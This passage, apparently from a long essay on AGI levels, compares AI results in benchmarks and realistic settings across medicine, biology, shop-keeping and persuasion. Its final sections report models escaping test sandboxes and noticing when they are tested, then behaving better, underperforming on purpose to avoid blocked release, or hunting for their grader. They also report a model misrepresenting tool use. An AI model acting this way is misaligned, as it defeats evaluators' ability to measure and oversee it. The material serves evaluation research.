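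Doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the best course of action for each. A separate group of doctors listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, such as an internet search. They collected 600 responses from each of the four groups.

| | Named at least one relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
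|---|---|---|
| Models alone, average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Participants using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

The participants with models did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming relevant conditions. People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one.

Bean and colleagues read the conversations to find out where the drop occurred. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, and in about 69% on average. So roughly 26 percentage points of the drop occurred before the model named a relevant condition, and at least 34 occurred afterwards.

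The first loss occurred partly because people didn't know what to tell the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the opening message contained only some of the necessary information, and in nine of these the user never added more symptoms. The models were also inconsistent. Two users described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

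Participants often failed to pick out a relevant condition after the model had named it. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and participants listed 1.33 in their final answers. A shorter list is less likely to include a correct answer, so the scoring probably accounts for some of this second loss.

The participants weren't ill, and they received £2.25 to play patients at a computer. Fear might make a real patient describe symptoms less clearly, but a real patient also knows far more about the pain than a volunteer can learn from a paragraph. The experiment shows what happened when the people involved were more realistic but the setting was still fairly artificial. Bean and colleagues recommend moving to more realistic conditions once models succeed in experiments like this, which is close to the logic of readiness levels.

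They also tried cheaper substitutes for human participants. On 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, the models usually passed, but they sometimes scored above 80% where the people using them scored below 20%. The researchers then had language models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, much more often than people did, and their results didn't show which scenarios people would find difficult when naming conditions. A developer who tests a medical chatbot only on simulated patients may therefore miss the most important failures.

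A different group of users can produce a very different result. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 medical students, those with a language model correctly diagnosed 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without. The cases and scoring also differed from those in the Oxford-led trial, so training can't explain the whole difference in results. Still, people who have studied medicine can judge a suggested diagnosis in a way that most of the public can't.

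However, qualified doctors don't always improve on what a model can do alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but did not clearly beat the AI alone. The first comparison shows whether AI helps people, and the second shows whether people with AI do worse than the AI alone. In Bean and colleagues' trial, the participants with AI did badly on both comparisons.

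That trial used models from 2024, and most studies of newer systems have not asked members of the public to use them. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports an evaluation by Ramaswamy and colleagues in which ChatGPT Health responded to more than half of the emergencies by advising the user to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice shifted significantly, mostly toward less urgent care, if family or friends had played down the symptoms. The odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), so the effect was probably large, but its size is very uncertain.

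Another study from 2026, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, tested models including GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3 Instant on 17 scenarios. Some versions resembled an organised medical record and others a message from a patient. The format affected how often a model seemed to underestimate an emergency. A failure rate from one format therefore doesn't establish how well newer models would do in conversation with patients.

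Both studies concern what a model does with a description it has been given. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* argues that tests usually skip the earlier stage, in which a patient turns an unfamiliar sensation into a description. Doctors help with this by asking questions. In a classic study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis the doctor made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. A test that begins with a complete written case therefore leaves out much of the work of diagnosis.

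### When several things change at once

In biology, language models have outperformed experts on exam-style benchmarks about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether this knowledge helped beginners in a physical laboratory by randomly assigning 153 novices to work with or without language models. On the main measure, completing a whole series of laboratory tasks, 5.2% of those with language models succeeded, compared with 6.6% of those without.

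If the groups were about equal in size, these percentages correspond to four people finishing with AI and five without. With so few finishers, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit or harm. Still, the result makes a very large benefit from mid-2025 models unlikely, at least for the series as a whole.

Unlike the benchmarks, this trial required novices to carry out procedures instead of answering questions about them. They worked in a room with equipment that could fail, and were judged on whether the work succeeded. They also had to know what to ask the model, as the participants in the medical trial did. Hong and colleagues note that benchmarks don't test whether a novice can draw out a model's expertise. The novices' trial can't show how much each of these differences affected the results, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with 2026 models.

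Vending-Bench, a benchmark by the company Andon Labs, puts a model in charge of a simulated vending machine for a long period. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. In the original results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly wrong.

Anthropic then worked with Andon Labs on Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money. Employees talked Claude into giving discounts, and Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and at one point told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

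The shop was a more realistic setting than the simulation, but its customers were unusual. Many worked for an AI company and enjoyed seeing what they could make the model do. Ordinary office workers might have bargained less, and a professional fraudster might have done more damage. Project Vend shows that running a real shop produced failures that mattered. But the shop didn't use the model that had done best in the simulation, so the project doesn't measure the effect of moving the same system out of a simulation.

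In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models ran the shop with better tools, including a system for tracking customers and their orders. Business improved and the shop mostly stopped losing money, although employees could still persuade the models to consider very bad deals. The setting was much the same, but both parts of the test article, the model and the software around it, had changed. A poor result in a realistic setting therefore describes one version of a system and can go out of date as quickly as a benchmark score.

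The most recent of these comparisons comes from AI research. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), point out that most tests of AI agents in this field use narrow tasks with answers that are easy to check. They instead gave agents the main research questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to investigate the questions, and the researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

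The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions themselves. The original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using GPT-5.6 Sol, ended similarly.

Two papers are a very small sample, and authors may undervalue an approach that differs from their own. But the study used models from 2026, so the models' age doesn't explain the results. The setting doesn't seem to be the main reason either, since this kind of work is normally done by writing code and running experiments on a computer, and the agents coped with that. They had trouble when the task changed, so that nobody had broken the question into well-defined pieces, and when the scoring changed, so that experienced researchers judged whether the result answered the question.

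### Results that held up in use

Results don't always get worse in realistic conditions. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, worked with OpenAI to test an assistant called AI Consult in 15 of its clinics, over nearly 40,000 patient visits. The assistant, which used GPT-4o, checked clinicians' notes as they worked and warned them about possible mistakes. According to physicians who reviewed a sample of the visits, clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

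The study involved real patients and clinicians in working clinics, so it was far more realistic than the trial with members of the public, which also tested GPT-4o, among other models. In the clinics, however, a trained person had already examined the patient and written down the findings, and didn't have to think of a question to ask. Penda also coached the clinicians in using the assistant. A realistic setting can therefore be easier than an artificial one if the people in it supply what the model needs.

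The study measured errors as judged by reviewers, and patients in the two groups did not report significantly different recoveries. It has no matching laboratory score, so it shows that the assistant was useful in practice but not whether it performed worse there than in the laboratory.

Hackenburg and colleagues found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) that AI changed people's attitudes more than laypeople and champion debaters did. They then recruited 19 professional canvassers from a British firm whose members had typically held about 10,000 conversations for various causes. The canvassers shifted attitudes by 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

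People can state an opinion on a questionnaire without giving anything up, so the researchers also measured whether people gave real money to a charity. By this measure, the AI was nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. The AI kept its advantage under a more realistic measure of success and against opponents with experience outside competitions.

The conversations still took place in writing. A door-to-door canvasser can't use tone of voice or a smile in a text chat, and may type more slowly than a model. The experiment shows that the model's advantage extends from attitudes to donations within a chat, but not whether canvassers would still do worse in person.

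### How much of each difference comes from the setting

The studies differ in which parts of the test they changed, so their results can't be averaged into a general penalty for realism. Setting here means the surroundings of the work, without the people:

| Comparison | Change in the result | What became more realistic | Part played by the setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests and maintainers' review | 24 points lower | Scoring | Almost none |
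| GDPval with shorter requests | Worse | The information supplied | Probably most of it |
| Models alone and with members of the public | From 94.9% to under 34.5% for conditions | People involved | Little, unless users count as part of it |
| Biology benchmarks and a physical laboratory | From above expert level to no measurable benefit for novices | All four parts | Unknown |
| Simulated and real shops | From a profit in most runs to a loss | Setting and people, with a different model | Probably some, but inseparable from the customers |
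| Narrow and open-ended AI research | Engineering completed, questions unanswered | Task and scoring | Probably little |
| Attitudes and donations | Advantage remained | Scoring | None, since both used text chats |

The best evidence that the setting alone affects results comes from GDPval's shortened requests, but only if missing context counts as part of the setting. The interpretation of the large drop in the medical trial likewise depends on how "environment" is defined. A DoD assessor, who regards users as part of the environment, would call the drop a failure in a more realistic environment, while someone who thinks of the environment as a place would say that the environment had hardly changed.

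Researchers could separate these effects by changing one part at a time. Suppose the railway company's system resolves 90% of complaints when it has complete records and actors play the customers. With the company's incomplete records it resolves 80%, and with real customers but complete records it resolves 70%. With both changes it might resolve only 40%, rather than the 60% expected from adding the two losses, because complaints that leave out the date of travel are hardest to resolve when the records don't contain it either. Researchers would have to test both changes together to find the extra 20-point loss, since it comes from the combination.

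## Arguments for and against tying AGI levels to test environments

A system's results can change a great deal when ordinary people use it or when some information is missing. This is a reason to care about test conditions, but not necessarily a reason to make AGI levels depend on them. Someone could accept all the measured differences and still think a level should be based only on what a system is able to do.

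### Ability without deployment

Morris and colleagues come close to this position in their fourth principle, "Focus on Potential, not Deployment". Their reasoning has three steps:

1. An AGI level should report what a system can do.
2. Whether anybody deploys the system also depends on law, ethics and public attitudes, none of which changes what it can do.
3. Therefore a level should not require deployment.

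A sound argument against requiring deployment for an AGI level is that deployment depends on law as well as on what a system can do. If one country allowed AI systems to prescribe medicine and its neighbour forbade it, the same system could have a higher level in the first country than in the second. Morris and colleagues similarly criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to economically valuable work. A system might be technically capable of such work but never produce any economic value because of legal, ethical or social obstacles.

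But this objection applies only to requiring deployment, and most technology readiness levels require less. At TRL 5 and 6, engineers demonstrate components or a prototype in a relevant environment. Terrain relative navigation reached TRL 6 partly through helicopter flights, six years before a mission relied on it to land on Mars. Even TRL 7 requires only a trial. Principle 4 itself requires a demonstration, which must take place under some conditions, and the objection to requiring deployment is no reason to leave those conditions unspecified.

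The principle conflicts with TRL 9, the top of the readiness scale, which requires real missions. *RAIL*'s nine-level readiness scale for AI requires a system in a regulated field to have a certificate from the competent authority at level 8. An AI system that reads X-rays might wait two years for its certificate without getting any better or worse at reading them, so Morris and colleagues are right to keep that kind of requirement out of a measure of ability.

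Abilities are also hard to report without mentioning conditions. Somebody who can swim a kilometre in a heated pool may not manage it in the sea in October, so "she can swim a kilometre" is incomplete. Morris and colleagues met the same difficulty with DALL-E 2. They had to specify who was using it, rating it Expert in theory but perhaps only Competent in the hands of most users.

A defender of Principle 4 could reply that, for work with people, a realistic test is already a small deployment. Testing a system that counsels people in distress in its operational environment means letting distressed people rely on it, and bad advice does as much harm in a trial as anywhere else. The testers would need informed consent, approval from an ethics committee and possibly a licence, so the obstacles that Morris and colleagues wanted to avoid would return. The trial of AI Consult in Nairobi covered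 nearly 40,000 patient visits, and it made little difference to those patients whether it was called a test or a deployment.

This reply is a good reason not to require an operational environment for every kind of work. It is a weaker reason not to require a relevant environment, in which testers can often stand in for the people at risk. In Bean and colleagues' medical trial, the participants only imagined being ill, and the trial still revealed failures that tests of the models alone missed. The reply also doesn't apply to tasks such as checking a company's old accounts, where testers can use real records without risk to anybody.

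Another option is shadow deployment, in which the system processes live data but nobody acts on its output. The scale in *RAIL* accepts this at level 7. A counselling system could read real conversations and draft replies that only the testers see. This would protect people from bad advice, but they couldn't respond to the system's replies, so the test couldn't show how a misunderstanding grows over an hour's conversation. Terrain relative navigation needed closed-loop landings for a similar reason.

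One argument against tying AGI levels to test environments is that a low TRL and a low AGI level mean different things. A technology at TRL 4 has been tested only in a laboratory and may work perfectly in the field, whereas a system at Level 1 performs about as well as an unskilled human. If AGI levels required a realistic test, giving a low level to a system that had not been tested this way would misdescribe its ability. It would be more accurate to say that the system has no level yet, or that it has reached a certain level only in the laboratory.

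### Many uses and no single operational environment

A general system raises a problem that a guidance algorithm doesn't. One could argue as follows:

1. The operational environment is the setting in which people will use the finished system, so the intended use determines it.
2. A general system has no single intended use.
3. Therefore it has no operational environment, and no level can require a test in one.

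The last step goes too far, because a system without a single use may have thousands of uses, each with its own operational environment. DoD faces a smaller version of this problem with a military radio, and lets engineers use accepted analysis to extend results from the important uses to the others. A general AI system has far more uses than a radio, and nobody has an accepted theory for extending results from one use to another.

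Charts of readiness against generality can be used to grade such systems. In *AI Watch*, a report for the European Commission, Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues (2022) arrange versions of a technology so that each covers everything the previous one did and more. A basic cleaning robot vacuums floors. A more general one would also pick things up, clean underneath and put them back, while people and pets move around it. Generality here includes both how many situations a technology can handle and how varied the conditions can be. For each version, the assessors look for the highest TRL that any company or research team has reached.

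The curves slope downward as the versions become more general. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues call this a trade-off, but the direction of the slope partly follows from how they construct the charts. If a robot that cleans the whole house has worked in real homes, it has also vacuumed floors there, so the narrow version can't have a lower TRL than the general one. The steepness of the curve is the informative part. A steep fall may mean the general version needs basic research. A flat curve at a medium TRL may mean that safety, usability or public expectations are holding the technology back.

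The assessments predate ChatGPT and are no guide to current systems. But the method shows that a general technology can have a TRL, though a high one is harder to reach because the evidence has to cover more. *RAIL* makes this a rule by giving a broad claim with narrower evidence only the level that the evidence supports for the broad claim. For example, a company that had tested an assistant on invoices in three firms could claim a high level for an invoice assistant, but only a much lower one for an assistant that does all office work.

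The method works only if someone can describe the most general version of a technology. "A system that does most cognitive tasks" is too vague to plan a test for, unlike "a robot that cleans the whole house". Martínez-Plumed and colleagues acknowledge that no standard scale of generality exists and that some technologies are hard to rank by scope. For example, a system that can do accounting and translation is neither more nor less general than one that can do law and chemistry, since neither set of tasks includes the other.

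Developers often make a general technology ready for use by narrowing it to a specific application. *Technology Readiness Levels for AI & ML* (Lavin and Renard, 2020), which uses its own version of the scale, from 0 to 9, gives the example of a new algorithm for Bayesian optimization, a method of finding the best settings when trials are slow or expensive. The developers first tried the algorithm on mathematical test problems. At level 4 they explored several applications, including choosing drug molecules, and by level 6 they had settled on adjusting solar panels throughout the day. In simulations covering the full range of sunlight, the algorithm remained stable in 98.8% of cases.

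That result is useful to the owner of a solar farm but provides almost no evidence about how the algorithm would work on drug molecules. The algorithm was as general as before, but the evidence for its readiness now concerned only one use. An AGI developer can't rely on evidence from one use to establish an AGI level, because the level is supposed to describe a general system.

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues mention the pencil as a technology that is both general and ready. People use pencils for shopping lists and for architectural drawings, but in each case the pencil has to do nearly the same thing, leave a mark on paper, so a few tests are enough for all its uses. Whether a few tests could be enough for a general AI system depends on how well success at one task predicts success at another, which researchers would have to measure.

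### Legg and Hutter's sum over all environments

Shane Legg, one of the authors of "Levels of AGI", had earlier worked with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter on a measure that needs no intended use at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from an informal definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They then take "a wide range" to mean every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Their formula is

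Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over every *μ* in *E*.

The symbols have the following meanings:

- *π* is the agent, which can be any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- *μ* is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward.
- *E* is the set of all computable environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
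- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in one environment, so it lies between 0 and 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the complexity of the environment, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every additional bit of complexity.
- Υ(*π*), the weighted total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

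For example, an environment with a complexity of 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024 and one with 13 bits has a weight of 1/8,192, so the same reward counts eight times as much in the simpler environment. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would earn a very high reward in chess and little elsewhere. Chess is fairly complex, so its weight is small. Legg and Hutter therefore rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards.

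One test environment isn't enough, because a single demonstration can mislead, even in a real setting. Suppose a questioner puts twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Anyone who answers "yes" receives the note, but a player who answers "yes" in the thirteenth round is shot. An intelligent player would have learned by then that "yes" earns money, and would die, while a less intelligent player who hadn't noticed might answer "no" and survive.

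The formula weakens the argument from generality, because it specifies a set of test environments for a system that has no intended use. An environment in Legg and Hutter's sense also includes the task and the scoring, since it determines what earns a reward. But they present the formula as a definition, not a practical test. Nobody can run an agent in infinitely many environments, and no program can compute *K* for every environment.

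Legg and Hutter suggest testing a sample instead. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) describes how to do this by picking the bits of a program at random. Each additional bit halves the probability of picking a particular program, so short programs turn up more often. The testers can run the agent in the environments these programs define and take a simple average of the results, because the sampling already weights the environments.

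*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that an agent's score depends almost entirely on environments with a complexity of 100 bits or less, although almost all environments are more complex than that. In ordinary computer text, 100 bits is enough for about 12 characters. A hospital ward would surely need a much longer description, so an AGI level based on this score would give the ward practically no weight, even though the formula includes it.

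The weights also depend on the reference computer. Legg and Hutter expected this to have only a minor effect on highly intelligent machines if the computer was simple, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that the measure is "entirely subjective". If two computers differ by only 20 bits in the complexity they assign to an environment, its weight changes by a factor of about a million. A reference computer could even have a hospital ward built into it, so that a very short program would describe the ward. Choosing the computer therefore means deciding which environments matter, much as DoD's review team does when it defines a relevant environment.

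Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects this justification. Someone who prefers simple explanations has no obvious reason to care more about how a system performs in a simple workplace than in a complicated one.

The weights also do not reflect difficulty. Legg and Hutter observe that an environment can be extremely complex and still give the full reward whatever the agent does. A readiness assessor looks for the conditions most likely to make a technology fail, but the formula has no term for those conditions.

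Some of these problems disappear if testers choose a smaller set of environments. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that a more restricted set of environments, *E*, can still define a measure. For an AGI level, testers might replace *E* with a register of real jobs and weight each job by the number of people who do it.

Random sampling from such a register could partly replace the missing theory. It would justify generalizing from tested to untested jobs, as aerodynamics justifies generalizing from a wind tunnel to an aircraft. Suppose testers drew 300 jobs at random, gave the system a realistic trial in each, and found that it succeeded in 270. They could estimate with 95% confidence that it would succeed in roughly 87 to 93% of the jobs on the register, without knowing what filing a tax return has in common with planning a conference.

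However, the estimate would apply only to jobs on the register and to the conditions of the trials. Nobody has a complete register of cognitive tasks, and people keep finding uses for AI that no existing list includes. A random sample is also likely to miss rare dangers. If one job in 1,000 contains a situation that the system handles disastrously, there is a 74% chance that none of the 300 jobs contains it. Testers would still have to look deliberately for the most stressing conditions, as DoD requires.

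Realistic tests are possible for a general system even though it has no single use. But someone has to choose the population of uses from which the tests are drawn, and the level holds only for that population. If a developer claims "Competent AGI" without naming a population, no sample of tests can support the claim.

### People who act on a level

The main argument for including the test environment is that people who use the levels need to know it. Morris and colleagues hope that shared definitions will help people compare models, assess risks, make predictions and set clear criteria for policy. A forecaster who bets on the date of Competent AGI, an employer who plans for it and a regulator who writes rules about it all care about what happens outside the test. Test results predict performance in use imperfectly, as the medical trial showed, so anyone who announces a level should state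 the test setting.

A regional health service might read that a system is a Competent AGI and use it to replace the staff on its night-time telephone line. The system may well match the median skilled adult when it receives a complete, typed description of each case, but on the telephone it would have to get that description from, for example, a frightened parent who doesn't know which symptoms matter. Replacing the staff could therefore be a serious mistake even if the level was correct.

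Lavin and Renard, who adapted the readiness scale to AI, write that there is nearly always a significant gap when a model moves from simulation to the real world, and their process requires explicit tests of that move. *RAIL* also adapts the scale to AI, and uses the test environment as its main criterion instead of reported performance. One reason it gives is that the environment better indicates how much risk remains between a demonstrated result and a dependable product.

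These arguments support stating the test setting, but a developer could state it beside the level instead of making it part of the level. Suppose one system reaches the 95th percentile in written exercises and nobody has tested it anywhere else, while another reaches the 60th percentile in working offices. A combined scale might put both at Level 2, the first for lack of realistic evidence and the second for lack of skill. An employer would want to treat them differently, because the first needs a field trial and the second needs to improve. Separate grades for skill and test setting would show this difference, and Martínez-Plumed and colleagues keep readiness and generality on separate axes for a similar reason.

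When a report gives a level and describes the test separately, the description tends to get lost. If a press release announces "Level 3" in its headline and describes the test in an appendix, people will soon remember only the headline. The same problem seems to have arisen with technology readiness levels (TRLs), since Beauchamp and Frerking had to warn people at NASA against quoting a TRL without naming the use.

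That example also shows that building conditions into a level has limits. A TRL already includes the type of environment, yet people still left out the use. An AGI level that included the test environment might guarantee some kind of realistic test without showing whether the system had worked in banks or in primary schools. Separate grades seem better on balance, as long as a claim that doesn't state the setting counts as incomplete. A regulator who needs a single threshold could still require both a certain level and a certain kind of test.

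### Whether AGI is worth announcing at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the assumption that employers and regulators should rely on AGI levels. In *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), they argue that no threshold of capability will have sudden economic effects. Those effects depend on adoption, which is slow because companies have to turn models into products and then change the way people work. An announcement that AGI has arrived would therefore give businesses and governments little guidance.

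Electric motors are a good historical example of the delay. Factory owners needed decades to get the full benefit because they first had to rearrange buildings and work organised around steam. An engineer who rated the motor "Competent" in 1890 would have been right, but the rating would have been a poor forecast of productivity in 1895.

Defining AGI by its effects, such as the share of work it does, would avoid this objection, but then nobody could say that a system was an AGI until years after its release, and a clumsy system with good marketing might qualify before a better one. Principle 4 rules out this kind of definition. Morris and colleagues agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that ability and adoption are different things, but they disagree about whether ability is worth marking with a milestone.

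More realistic tests would address only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. A field trial in ten hospitals might show that staff can't fit a system into their routines, one cause of slow adoption, but it wouldn't show how long 1,000 other hospitals would take to buy the system and retrain their staff. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues deliberately exclude costs, regulatory delays and social acceptance from their assessments, and note that robotic vacuum cleaners have reached TRL 9 without transforming society. They consider TRL 9 necessary for a technology to transform society, but not sufficient. A realistic demonstration is therefore useful to a government as evidence that large effects have become possible, but not as a forecast of when they will occur.

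### Warnings about dangerous abilities

Some AI systems could cause harm without being widely adopted. For example, a single criminal could use one to break into hospital computers. Demonstrating this ability in its operational environment would require attacking a real hospital, so any warning based on the result would come too late. Safety is therefore a reason to let dangerous abilities count toward an AGI level without an operational demonstration.

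OpenAI had to make a decision of this kind about its Astra model in August 2026. The company's Preparedness Framework sets out how it evaluates severe risks and which safeguards it needs before deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity. It based this on internal evaluations from the previous few days and on experts' assessments. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company expanded its safety testing, slowed the model's development and paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

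On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that by 1 September, after more evaluations, the company believed Astra met the threshold. This meant that, "with the right tools and access", the model could find unknown weaknesses in many strongly defended systems and work out largely by itself how to exploit them.

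The precautions began 25 days before OpenAI was ready to say that Astra had the ability. If OpenAI's rules had required confirmation first, staff could have continued under the old safeguards for those weeks. Outsiders have to take the evidence partly on trust because OpenAI was judging its own model, but it was sensible to start the precautions before confirmation.

The safety argument rules out waiting for a real attack, but it still allows realistic tests of dangerous abilities. Testers can build an isolated network with up-to-date defences and people who respond to alarms, which would be a relevant environment in DoD's sense. A model's success there would be much more informative than its answers to written questions.

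On the other hand, a realistic test of a dangerous ability can itself be dangerous. A convincing network needs working tools and perhaps some outside connections, and each may give the model a way out. Axios notes that other models had operated outside their testing sandboxes before OpenAI's announcement. Some precautions therefore have to be in place before the test begins, when the evidence is still weak.

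Warnings and claims of usefulness need different standards of evidence because mistakes in them have different consequences. Precautions are worthwhile if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that a model has a dangerous ability, *H* is the harm it would then cause and *C* is the cost of precautions that would prevent the harm. If the harm would be 100 times the cost, any probability above 1% is enough.

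Suppose a hospital is deciding whether to let an AI system run its switchboard. If a failure would cost four times as much as a success would save, the hospital needs to be more than 80% sure that the system works. A 30% probability would easily justify precautions against the dangerous model, but it would be far too low to justify letting the system run the switchboard.

Testers should also use different conditions for warnings and for claims of usefulness. For a warning, they need to know the most that a model could do for a skilled and determined user, so they should give it good tools and expert help. OpenAI's phrase "with the right tools and access" fits this purpose. An unhelpful interface would make the result falsely reassuring. For a claim of usefulness, testers need to know what the system does for ordinary users in everyday conditions, so expert help would make the result misleading.

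Weak evidence can justify precautions, but a company could try to profit from this lower standard. For example, announcing that a model may be dangerously good at finding security flaws also advertises it to anyone who wants to find them. Weak evidence should therefore not be enough to give a model a level that customers will read as proof of ability.

Morris and colleagues want their levels both to measure progress and to assess risk. They expect each level to bring its own risks, and think the most extreme risks are most likely to emerge at the Exceptional and Superhuman levels. If a law imposed safety duties on every system at Level 4, and that level required a realistic demonstration, a developer could avoid the duties by not running the test. The readiness scale seldom creates this incentive, because developers normally want a high TRL and are keen to supply the evidence. A safety rule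 has to apply while the evidence is still missing, as OpenAI's precautions did when the company could not yet rule out a dangerous ability.

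## How testing an AI system differs from testing hardware

Testers need a definition of a realistic test whether they include the setting in an AGI level or grade it separately. The readiness scale's definitions were made for hardware, and they depend on assumptions that testers can't rely on with an AI model. For example, a valve in a vacuum chamber can't detect that it is in a test, has had no earlier exposure to the test, and will be the same valve next week.

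### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that somebody is testing it. Hobbhahn recalls in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that testers at Apollo Research, which examines models for deceptive behaviour, first saw it arise spontaneously in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In about 1 or 2% of cases, the model's written reasoning contained a remark that the scenario might be a test.

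In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported a much higher figure from an experimental training run in the development of OpenAI's o3 model. Over the run, the share of alignment test cases in which the model's reasoning showed awareness of the test rose from 2% to 20.6%. Alignment tests check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, for example by not falsifying a log. OpenAI explained in March 2026 that the run came before any safety training and did not include alignment scenarios, so the awareness seems to have been a by-product of training for ability.

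The researchers also edited models' reasoning to see whether awareness of being tested affected behaviour. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed remarks about being in a test, and rarer when they inserted such remarks. Some of the models' good behaviour was therefore a response to being tested.

An AGI level rates ability, and recognising a test doesn't help a model solve harder problems. In the o3 run, awareness of alignment tests stayed at zero during tests of ability. But a model can do badly on purpose. In one scenario designed to detect this, testers told the model that scoring above a certain threshold would block its release. The finished o3 misbehaved in 10.8% of samples, compared with 1.7% at an earlier stage of training. The scenario gave the model a strong motive to underperform, so the result doesn't show that models hold back on ordinary tests. Awareness can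 also raise a score. Hobbhahn describes a version of the model that regularly searched its files for the program that would grade it.

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting its written remarks about being tested gives only a minimum rate of recognition. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Mythos 5 had significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always put it into words.

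Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, instead asked models directly about 746 records of AI use, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each record, a model answered up to five questions, such as whether the purpose was to complete a practical task or to measure performance. The record's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test. The researchers then calculated the probability that a random test record would score higher than a random record of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1.

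The 12 models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. The newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. Li and colleagues treat these figures as an upper limit, because a model that can't tell testing from real use when asked is unlikely to notice the difference unprompted. That assumes the model answers honestly, which they did not test. The models also responded to some cues unrelated to testing, generally judging records written by Claude to be more like real use than records written by GPT or Gemini models.

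### Tests built from real usage

A test that consists of real requests should be harder to recognise. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI builds one:

1. Take recent ChatGPT conversations and remove information that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
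4. Count how often the replies contain each kind of misbehaviour, and use that rate as a forecast.
5. After release, measure the same rates in real use and compare.

The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations as real use or evaluation. It labelled 5.38% of the real conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.12% of the simulated ones and 98.9% to 100% of the traditional tests, depending on the test. The traditional tests often had giveaways, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py".

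The forecasts were fairly good overall. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and later found 35.2.

As in the 2007 test of terrain relative navigation on recorded flight data, the inputs are real but the loop isn't closed, because the user in the recording never sees the new reply. The method also measures misbehaviour rather than skill. OpenAI's researchers think it could measure other properties, but a test of skill would need a way to score the replies, and people who ask a chatbot for help don't usually supply the right answer.

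### Tests in the training data

Engineers can test valves in the same vacuum chamber for decades, because testing one valve does not change the next. But a published AI test can end up in the next model's training data, which testers call contamination, and the model may then give memorized answers.

SWE-bench Verified, the benchmark of 500 software problems whose patches METR showed to maintainers, is a well-documented case. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5 questioned versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every problem, trying different approaches over 15 turns. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or details of the problem word for word. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the problem's identification code.

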